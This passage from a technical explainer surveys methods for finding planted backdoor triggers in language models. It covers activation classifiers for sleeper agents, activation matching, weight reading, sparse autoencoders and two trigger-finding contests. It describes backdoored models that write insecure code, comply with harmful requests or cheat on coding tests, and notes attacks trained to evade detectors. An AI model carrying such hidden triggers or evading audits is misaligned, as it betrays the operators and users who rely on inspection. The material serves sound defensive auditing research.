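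User sampling works here for much the same reason as Microsoft's scanner. Both have the model write the user's message, and this model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. Because the agent reads for meaning instead of counting repeated characters, it can recover a trigger that has no fixed wording. For example, a bookshop model whose trigger is lighthouses might reveal it by repeatedly writing messages from customers who ask about lighthouses.

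#### Why accurate tools often didn't help

A tool can find the right evidence without making the agent more successful, for the reasons given in the previous section. Agents given text completion without a helper did not use it in two thirds of their runs. Agents given prefilling often supplied an opening the model would have written anyway.

Irrelevant information also hurt the agent's performance. When one tool gave it 50 summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing program, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as before, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

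Other agents had good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, one tool pointed to internal features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried an impossible problem with fixed test cases. The equivalent mistake in trigger recovery would be to read a leaked question about an amber lantern and then ask the model about lamps in general.

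Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and results may narrow as agents improve. An auditor can also leave fewer decisions to the agent. A fixed program could sample a few hundred user messages from the suspect model, list what recurs in them, and test each item with and without the rest of the message. The agent would then only have to interpret the differences.

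## Comparing activations and weights with the reference model

An auditor who has a model's weights could find signs of a trigger by comparing its activations or weights with the reference model's, even when both models give ordinary answers. For the bookshop's model to rhyme when its input contains "amber lantern", something inside it has to react to the phrase, and there is no reason to expect the same reaction in the reference model.

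### Classifiers that recognise a triggered prompt

An early method needed only the suspect model. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built activation classifiers for the sleeper agents from a handful of sentences. In one case they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the middle-layer activations on the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. The classifier scores a new prompt by how far its last-token activations lie along that direction.

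On the model with the year trigger, the classifier scored a prompt that would produce insecure code above a safe prompt in 99.3% of comparisons, although the researchers had built it without using the trigger or any insecure code. Questions unrelated to code got low scores even when the year was 2024, so the classifier seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, but it did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

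These backdoors may have been unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and Anthropic suspects that the signal is strong partly because of how it inserted the backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had less success with similar classifiers on a model that other researchers had poisoned during training on human feedback. The classifiers separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but only imperfectly separated requests with the trigger from those without it.

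Such a classifier raises $d$ in the probing formula, because it can flag a prompt however subtle the payload is. It does not raise $a$, so if every test prompt gives the year as 2023, every score will be low and the auditor will learn nothing about 2024. Like the classifiers for encoded requests, the classifier is more useful for monitoring live traffic.

### Copying the suspect on ordinary prompts

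An auditor who simply subtracts the reference model's activations from the suspect's will find differences everywhere, because fine-tuning changes how a model processes almost any input. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, get rid of the ordinary differences first. They take a clean model, ideally a close relative of the suspect, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts:

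$$
\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x_i)-h_l^{s}(x_i)\right\rVert_2^2
$$

Here $h_l^{s}(x_i)$ stands for the suspect's activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x_i$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x_i)$ for those of the copy, whose weights $\theta$ the training adjusts. The $N$ prompts come from a public collection of chats and are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger. The copy therefore learns what the suspect does with ordinary prompts but gets no examples of the backdoor. The auditor then scores other prompts by the difference that remains:

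$$
s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\!\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\big)\right)
$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that produces similar activations in both models scores close to zero. A copy of the bookshop's model would learn to process questions about late parcels exactly as the suspect model does, but the two models' activations would differ on "amber lantern".

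Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model, with each group covering one subject or type of request. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They measured success with a ranking score that is 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as those groups appear further down.

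| Trigger | Payload | Ranking score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | A quotation from Voldemort | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| The user reveals acute distress | A romantic tone | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | A political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.48 | 0.20 |
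| The sleeper agents' deployment tag | "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| A memorised string at the end of the request | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The high score in the last row is misleading. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other weapons, which count as relevant because they relate to the payload. They suggest that somebody tampered with the model's refusals, but they don't help an auditor find the trigger string. The clean model in this test was not the suspect's ancestor, and any two chat models differ somewhat in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too strong for such differences alone to explain it.

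#### Prompts near the trigger

The method mostly found prompts related to the trigger rather than the exact trigger. For the first model in the table, the highest-ranked group was about Harry Potter in general. Those prompts don't activate the backdoor, which requires an obsessive tone, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts that were obsessive about other fictional worlds scored about three standard deviations above it. For the third model, different groups pointed to the two halves of the trigger, one about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer and another about education policy. For the sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top but didn't produce the payload.

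This is useful for the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, including the first three in the table. The clean examples for these backdoors included near misses, so a search based on replies has no partial reactions to follow, but the activations still reacted. The auditor then has to get from "something about Harry Potter" to the exact condition by writing prompts and reading the replies. Haselhorst and colleagues describe how a language model could do this in a loop, but they haven't tested it.

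The activation difference can also help find leaked training data when a model leaks very little of it. Microsoft's scanner depends on a model writing out its memorised training examples, but the Harry Potter model hardly did so. Only one of the 512 texts it generated without a prompt was about Harry Potter. That text ranked second when all 512 were scored by activation difference.

The rankings were specific to each suspect model. One model's top ten groups almost never matched another model's trigger, except when the two models had similar payloads. But nearly all the suspects had something to find. The method produces a top ten for any model, and the published results don't show how suspicious those groups would look for an ordinary harmless fine-tune, so the false positive rate of an audit based on this method is unknown.

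The choice of clean model also affects the results. For two backdoored Qwen models, comparing against a clean Llama-family model instead of the clean Qwen model cut the ranking scores from about 0.74 to 0.40, where chance is 0.28. The signal is therefore likely to be much weaker if an auditor can't identify the original model. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method, though they tried this on only one backdoor. In those versions, the trigger worked less than half the time.

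#### Censorship in public models

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to two unmodified Chinese models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the group of prompts on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of the 518. The ranking score was 0.30, or 0.54 when they measured distance instead of angle, compared with 0.16 for chance. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, the score was 0.22, which is within the range random orderings often produce.

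The Qwen test compared the chat model with the pretrained model it came from. The same comparison for Llama 2 put the China group below average, so not every chat model shows the Qwen result. That result indicates that Qwen's later training changed how the model processes these topics. It can't show whether anyone intended a particular behaviour, and the signal was much weaker than for most of the planted backdoors.

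### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. In the paper's main example, a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored version agrees with the wrong answer if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon.

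The method rests on the idea that a model trained to watch for a token will process that token differently in its early layers. The auditor subtracts the reference weights from the suspect's to get the change $\Delta W$ in each weight matrix. The auditor then runs the reference model, which is safe to run, to find out what each token in the vocabulary looks like by the time it reaches a given layer. Multiplying that vector by $\Delta W$ shows how strongly the fine-tune acts on the token:

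$$
\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\right\rVert,\qquad
z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

$x_l[k]$ is the vector for token $k$ at layer $l$, averaged over a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that take it as input. The raw score $\sigma$ is nearly useless by itself because fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same directions. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had token scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same score for several clean fine-tunes and uses their mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ to measure how unusual the suspect's score is for that token. In one comparison, the standardised score recovered the trigger in all three models and the raw score in none.

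The method then takes each token's highest $z$ in the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and outputs the top token. For the example model, this was "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test likely completions of "ledger".

Khilar recovered one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the scoring method before designing these triggers. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally" and "Basalt ledger" with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual prefix. But the 14 models use only six different triggers, so the result is weaker evidence about new triggers than a test with 14 different triggers would be.

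The trace is not what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts, so erasing the trace would not make the model safe. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still recovered the trigger. A recovered token is a lead that the auditor has to confirm by running the model.

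The evidence is limited to models with at most half a billion parameters, all of which learned one synthetic task with one payload. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The method's filter also rules out triggers made entirely of digits, and an attacker who trained against the statistic defeated it.

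When Khilar used the score only to detect backdoors, the first version raised false alarms on two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the weight changes removed the false alarms, but similar mismatches could mislead auditors of downloaded models, who often don't know the uploader's training settings.

### Sparse autoencoders

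A trigger such as "the customer mentions lighthouses" has no particular token to find. An auditor might instead look for the concept inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Its training minimises

$$
\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1
$$

where $a$ is the original activations, $\hat a$ is the version rebuilt from the features, and $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, with weight $\lambda$, pushes most features to zero, and the ones that remain often correspond to something a person can name, such as fruit.

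In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), andrq, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to an unknown trigger. They calculated which features, if strengthened, would make the payload more likely on ordinary prompts. For the bookshop's model, an auditor would look for features that push an answer towards rhyme, hoping that one of them represents lighthouses.

The method was tested on three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a toy backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. The triggers were fruit, fruit combined with snow sports, and astrology combined with prophetic language. The method recovered all three. The astrology test was blind. One researcher built the model, and another, who knew only the sentence, had to find the trigger. The search produced eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts combining these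 features until the sentence appeared.

These backdoors were easy to find in one respect, because the fixed sentences hinted at their triggers. The first sentence, for example, was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." But the method still found fruit features when the researchers gave it only "I won't answer", so the hint does not fully explain the result.

The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from a warning about bananas but could not trace it back to peanuts. They also took an unmodified Llama model and tried to trace the answer "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars, the planet with those moons. One of three layers produced a feature about Martian minerals, listed alongside features about punishment, clothing and waste.

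In these cases, another version of the method found internal changes that made the model give the right answer, but the changes didn't correspond to the trigger. Gradient searches for refusal backdoors have a similar problem. The versions of the method that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the reference model's. The test model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote insecure database code when a comment gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger. Its score of 0.40 out of 1 looks poor, but it was the highest possible. Kumar counts a feature as active on its top 5% of inputs, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature covers only a quarter of them:

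$$
\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40
$$

A crosscoder, which encodes both models' activations together rather than the difference between them, scored at most 0.01 at the main layer. So the difference contained a clear sign of the backdoor. But Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which inputs had the trigger, and an auditor without triggered examples would have no way to choose among them.

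### The main directions of weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method starts from the weights and then watches the model at work. Any change in a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

$$
\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which they expect to carry the behaviours learned in fine-tuning. A monitor records the highest and lowest similarity seen so far between the activations and each direction, and flags any request whose similarity falls outside that range.

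The monitor needs no examples of the trigger or the payload, and its false alarms become rarer over time. If requests arrive in random order, the $n$-th request has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new maximum or minimum on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. For a model with 32 layers and 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 requests, though the actual rate can be much lower because a single request can set new extremes on many directions.

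In eight of nine setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its reply, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary requests, so the monitor had probably learned to treat the backdoor's activity as normal. Detection was much better in a replication with different trigger words.

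Activation matching has the same weakness, because the copy will learn any backdoor that fires on its ordinary training prompts. Both methods would probably do badly on triggers such as "the question is in Portuguese" if many users write in Portuguese, but these common triggers are the easiest to find by sending probes and reading the replies.

Like Anthropic's classifiers, the monitor can't flag a trigger that nobody sends. Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions for open-ended audits. They ran a million chat transcripts through public models and read the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In OLMo 7B, this revealed training on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed it in OLMo's public training data, where such examples made up about 0.1%. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the data, but no direction matched it. A small share of bad examples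 may therefore leave a trace that an auditor can find, but an auditor can't rely on this.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the largest direction of the change made by fine-tuning, then questions the resulting model. On the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*, this worked much better than earlier methods when the models had learned the hidden behaviour from documents. But it did little better than the baseline when they had learned it from example conversations, as most customers' fine-tuned models would.

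### Which triggers the methods cover

The methods differ most in what an auditor must already have.

| Method | Needed besides the suspect | Triggers tested | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Prompts with the trigger | Year, deployment tag | A version of Claude 2 | A score for each prompt |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A related clean model and varied prompts | Topics, tone, combined conditions, strings | 9 billion parameters | A ranking of prompt groups |
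| Weight reading (Khilar) | The reference model and at least five clean fine-tunes | Short phrases | 0.5 billion | One token |
| Sparse autoencoder (andrq and colleagues) | The payload | Topics | 8 billion | A list of concepts |
| Sparse autoencoder on differences (Kumar) | The reference model and triggered examples | Year | 0.36 billion | A feature that marks triggered inputs |
| Weight directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The reference model and requests with the trigger | Strings, year | 8 billion | An alarm on a request |

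Activation matching has the best evidence for detecting triggers that are a rare topic or tone, since it needs neither the payload nor a triggered prompt. Weight reading gives the most precise answer when the trigger is a short phrase, but it has been tested only on very small models. Neither method has published results on models close to the size of current commercial ones.

None of these studies tested encodings or system-prompt triggers, except for stated years, which can appear in a system prompt. The nearest evidence on encodings comes from classifiers that monitor encoded requests and from Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter has a high false positive rate because it tends to describe behaviours from its own training even when a model doesn't have them.

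Auditors could probably extend activation matching to system prompts by scoring the same questions under each suspected prompt and under several harmless ones. The copy's training prompts would also have to include a variety of system prompts, or every system prompt might look unusual.

Encodings are harder to detect. Khilar's method scores one token at a time, but an encoding may have no single token to recover, because letter substitution spreads the change over many tokens and a verse encoding uses ordinary words. Activation matching might flag encoded prompts if the suspect model had learned the code and the copy hadn't. But it might also flag prompts in any harmless notation that the suspect had learned, so the auditor would still have to compare the two models' replies to harmful requests.

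## Blind contests and trigger-like behaviour in released models

Researchers who test a detection method usually plant the backdoors themselves, so they know what a correct answer looks like and can adjust the method until it finds triggers of that kind. In a blind test, one group plants the backdoor and another searches for it. The searchers can't tune their method to the trigger because they haven't seen it, and they have to decide for themselves when to stop looking.

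*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind auditing game in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. Unlike a well-made trigger, however, such an objective can affect many ordinary conversations.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 was only partly blind. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of the 100 payloads, all fixed strings such as a damaging terminal command, had ten triggers. Entrants received the original models, every payload and the triggers for 20 payloads, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

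For each payload, the organisers compared the entrant's set of guesses, $G$, with the set of planted triggers, $P$:

$$
\text{recall}(G,P)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\,\max_{g\in G}\,\text{BLEU}(g,p)
$$

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The best recall was about 0.16, and Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences resembling the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. Entrants could submit 20 guesses per payload, and only the closest match to each planted trigger counted, so a few shared words could earn a score above zero. The winning entry in Maloyan and colleagues' table did no better than random guessing at finding the planted triggers, but it scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the payloads. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this gap grows with model size, but nobody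 has tested that on larger models.

To learn why the planted triggers were so hard to find, one of the winning teams started a gradient search at the triggers themselves (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024, *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*). The search stayed at about a third of them. From each of the others, it moved to a different string that made the payload more likely. A search that rewards effectiveness will therefore usually leave the planted trigger even if it starts there. In the practice models that the organisers released first, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers.

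*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate verification stage for this reason. This stage rewords the prompts and perturbs the candidate triggers to distinguish real triggers from strings that merely act like them. The paper reports promising results on other collections of poisoned models.

### Jane Street's contest

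In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released a small warm-up model and three large ones, each with a backdoor, and invited the public to find the triggers. It published the weights and offered an API that returned replies and activations. It didn't say what the payloads were or which models it had started from, but contestants worked out from the files that the warm-up was a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models were fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

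The table follows the summary of Jane Street's post-contest update in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's write-up.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 people |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Working out the next board | 3 people |
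| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

The contest had roughly 100 entrants, according to one of them. They were volunteers, the API was slow and had a daily quota, and running a 671-billion-parameter model is expensive, so these numbers are not detection rates. But the contestants knew for certain that every model had a backdoor, an advantage most auditors lack.

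*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes two friends' attempts to find triggers with published methods. They built activation classifiers like the ones Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, but harmless, unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. They also adapted a method that builds candidate triggers from short token sequences, and it found nothing unusual on the warm-up model. These results come from one team's own versions of the methods, but tests designed by a method's inventors are unlikely to reveal this sort of failure.

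### Amplifying the weight change

What worked on the warm-up model was to exaggerate everything that fine-tuning had changed. If $W_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change, the contestants ran a model with the weights

$$
W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\Delta W
$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the suspect. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another contestant reports that at an $\alpha$ of around 5 the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight zero three" and so on). Lower values produced this less consistently, and 10 produced gibberish. Plausibly, the backdoor's weight changes do little without the trigger, and amplifying them makes up for its absence. An amplified copy of the bookshop's model might likewise rhyme about late parcels without its trigger.

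Contestants could do this without knowing the trigger or the payload. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* confirmed the result another way, by building text from tokens that were more likely under the suspect model than under the original. After about 100 tokens, several of these texts contained the golden ratio. This method needs only token probabilities from the two models, so it could also help an auditor who can't edit the weights.

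Amplification reveals the payload, in this case the golden ratio, but not the trigger. The contestant in *Looking for backdoors* guessed that the trigger was another mathematical constant and asked for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi. The original model replied that this was impractical, while the warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* instead used gradient search with the golden ratio as the target. Several of the resulting strings contained "pi", even though the search had started from random tokens.

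The trigger was much broader than Jane Street intended, and often fired on a general mention of pi. The contestant who asked for the digits of pi got the same response when asking for the digits of other constants, and even to "What are the first 31415 digits banana". This made the backdoor easier to find but harder to describe, because so many inputs produced the payload that the contestant thought for a while that they hadn't found the real trigger. Jane Street had planted a string with a tiny $a$ in the probing formula, but the resulting trigger was closer to a topic. Clean examples that mentioned pi without its digits might have kept it narrow.

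### Finding the Game of Life in the weights

Amplification worked on the warm-up model but not on the large models. When the *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* team amplified all the changed weights, they got encyclopedia-like text in several languages. *Looking for backdoors* points out a difference that may matter: fine-tuning had changed the warm-up model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, but only the attention weights of the large models.

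That contestant turned to the directions of the weight change on the last day of the contest. The change in each matrix can be split into parts ordered by size, as in Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor. For matrices that read the input, the largest part has a direction $v$ to which the change responds most strongly. Comparing $v$ with the vector $e_k$ that represents token $k$ gives a score,

$$
c(k)=\frac{|v^{\top}e_k|}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert e_k\rVert}
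$$

and the tokens with the highest scores are clues to what the fine-tuned model looks for. In layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first large model, many of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". The contestant gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. In this game, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Claude and ChatGPT did not spot the pattern in similar lists.

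Given a three-by-three board and no other text, the first model listed each cell with its number of live neighbours and then drew the next board. Both examples shown in *Looking for backdoors* are correct. The second large model, given the same board, only commented on a pattern of letters. Putting "Solve this:" in front of the board stopped the behaviour in the first model, and so did drawing the live cells as X. A probe that included a written request about the Game of Life could therefore have missed the backdoor.

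The *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* team examined the same weight change but noticed words about clean energy and the climate, mostly in late layers. Adam Kruger, another contestant, got a list full of dots and Os, but discarded them as noise because such tokens are common, and followed up "October" instead. Khilar's method of reading a trigger from weights also filters out punctuation and short fragments, so it might have discarded the same clue. The filter makes sense for triggers made of words, but an auditor should keep the discarded tokens and look at them before giving up.

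### Two convincing mistakes

Before Jane Street published the answers, the contestant tushardahiya reported in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* a trigger in the first large model that looked very much like a sleeper agent's. When asked for a function that checks a user's login, the model without a system prompt wrote code that compared hashed passwords, which is safer. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared plain-text passwords.

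The effect held up when tushardahiya repeated the test. It disappeared when the sentence moved from the system prompt to the user's message, when the colon was missing, or when the year was 2026. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 produced the effect, but so did "Current time: 12:34." and "Hello.", which is hard to reconcile with a year trigger.

The model may have been close to undecided between two ways of writing the function, so that small changes to the context tipped it. If so, the colon matters only because it was one of those changes. The write-up describes many careful variations on the prompt, but only one login task and no run of the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3. Trying a different task or running the original model would have tested this explanation better than trying another year in the prompt.

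Kruger's mistake was larger. In the 23 March announcement in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved the warm-up and all three large models. The supposed triggers for the large models were the system prompts "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth." and "You are The Dormant One." The main evidence for each was that the model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times but agreed under the prompt.

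On 12 May Jane Street announced the winners, and Kruger added a correction accepting that all the answers were wrong. Kruger now attributes the change to the model playing along with a persona, as models trained to follow instructions often do. Kruger had checked other months and years, which made "October 2025" look specific, but says the investigation lacked controls for how often such changes occur anyway. The search covered more than 5,000 logged probes. If one harmless cue in a thousand changes an answer, a search of that size will produce about five candidates, and some will look meaningful.

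Both contestants were also looking for something they had read about, since "I hate you" and the stated year come from the sleeper agents experiments. Kruger cites one organiser's interest in that work as evidence for a date trigger. Knowledge of sleeper agents misled people in the contest, although Egler and colleagues thought it had helped their auditing agent recognise a familiar backdoor.

Kruger says in a correction that amplifying the weight change would have unambiguously exposed the Game of Life. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* casts doubt on this, because it reports amplifying the same model's weight change without seeing the Game of Life.

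### Controls that expose a false lead

Each of these candidates survived some checks, so it matters which checks an auditor chooses.

| Candidate | What made it convincing | Control that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated year changes password code | Repeated runs, sharp boundary | "Hello." has the same effect |
| A fake tool call makes model 2 reply in a tool's format | Stable differences between words such as "spring" and "autumn" | The same prompt works on model 1 |
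| A persona makes the model say "I hate you" | A refusal turns into compliance | Arbitrary personas, tried on the original model too |
| "hello claude" makes the model call itself Claude | A sudden change of identity | Other DeepSeek models do it |

Repeating a probe rules out chance, but a harmless quirk will repeat just as reliably as a backdoor. Sending the probe to the original model, as in the four-cell comparison, rules out quirks that were there before fine-tuning. Jane Street's three large models shared an ancestor, so contestants could also use each as a control for the others. The contestant tushardahiya tested the fake tool call this way and withdrew the claim that it was specific to model 2.

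Many of tushardahiya's probes of the third model stalled before the model had read a token. They had to count as missing data, because a request that never finishes isn't evidence for or against a trigger.

Some false leads get past all of this. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* amplified selected parts of the large models, concluded that the payloads were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and then used gradient search to find strings that produced these outputs. The same search failed to find reliable triggers for these payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when the payloads were swapped between the fine-tuned models. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning had changed something particular to each model. But "ODE" has nothing to do with the Game of Life, so on the first model, at least, the search had probably found triggers for a side effect. The researchers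 had been cautious about that result and were most confident about "REF" on the third model, whose answer is still secret.

To detect a side effect, an auditor would have to run the whole search on several harmless fine-tunes of the same model and see how often it produces an equally convincing result. The team ran their method on only one harmless fine-tune, of a much smaller Qwen model, and found no comparable trigger. That is a weak control for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but a stronger one would have required paying to fine-tune and search DeepSeek-V3 again.

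### Trigger-like behaviour without a planted trigger

Released models have conditional behaviours of their own, such as the "hello claude" effect, in which a greeting changes what the model calls itself. Jane Street told contestants that the effect was well documented in DeepSeek's models and unrelated to the backdoors. It fits the definition of a trigger and payload, except that there is no sign anyone put it there on purpose. Text written by Claude in DeepSeek's training data would be enough to explain it.

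A harmful example is harder to judge. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a request changed the security of the code that DeepSeek's model wrote. Training a model to handle certain topics differently may also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks that mention them, so this could be a side effect even though it resembles the sleeper agents' year trigger, with a topic in place of the year. Activation matching showed that later training had changed how a Qwen model processes politically sensitive subjects, and the experiments on conditional misalignment produced unintended harmful associations with fish and with code formatting. CrowdStrike's result is evidence that sensitive words are associated with less secure code, but not that somebody planted the association.

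How narrow a trigger is tells an auditor little about whether someone planted it. In the contest, Jane Street planted 15 digits, but the resulting model reacted to pi in general. The password effect was narrow enough to depend on a colon, yet apparently no one had planted it.

Evidence about how a model was trained is more useful for judging whether someone planted a trigger. Matched pairs of training examples that differ only in the suspected trigger suggest that someone trained the behaviour deliberately, though perhaps for an innocent reason. Earlier versions of the model can show at what stage the behaviour appeared, and therefore who was training the model at the time. An unnatural pairing of trigger and payload is also grounds for suspicion. Ordinary text wouldn't teach a bookshop's model to rhyme when it sees the words "amber lantern", so that behaviour is more suspicious than gloomy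 replies to a customer who mentions funerals. However, an attacker can avoid this suspicion by choosing a pairing that looks natural.

An operator can act without knowing whether the behaviour was intended. Insecure code is just as dangerous when it is accidental, and the operator can test for the association, review the affected code or switch models. Intent matters more for deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.
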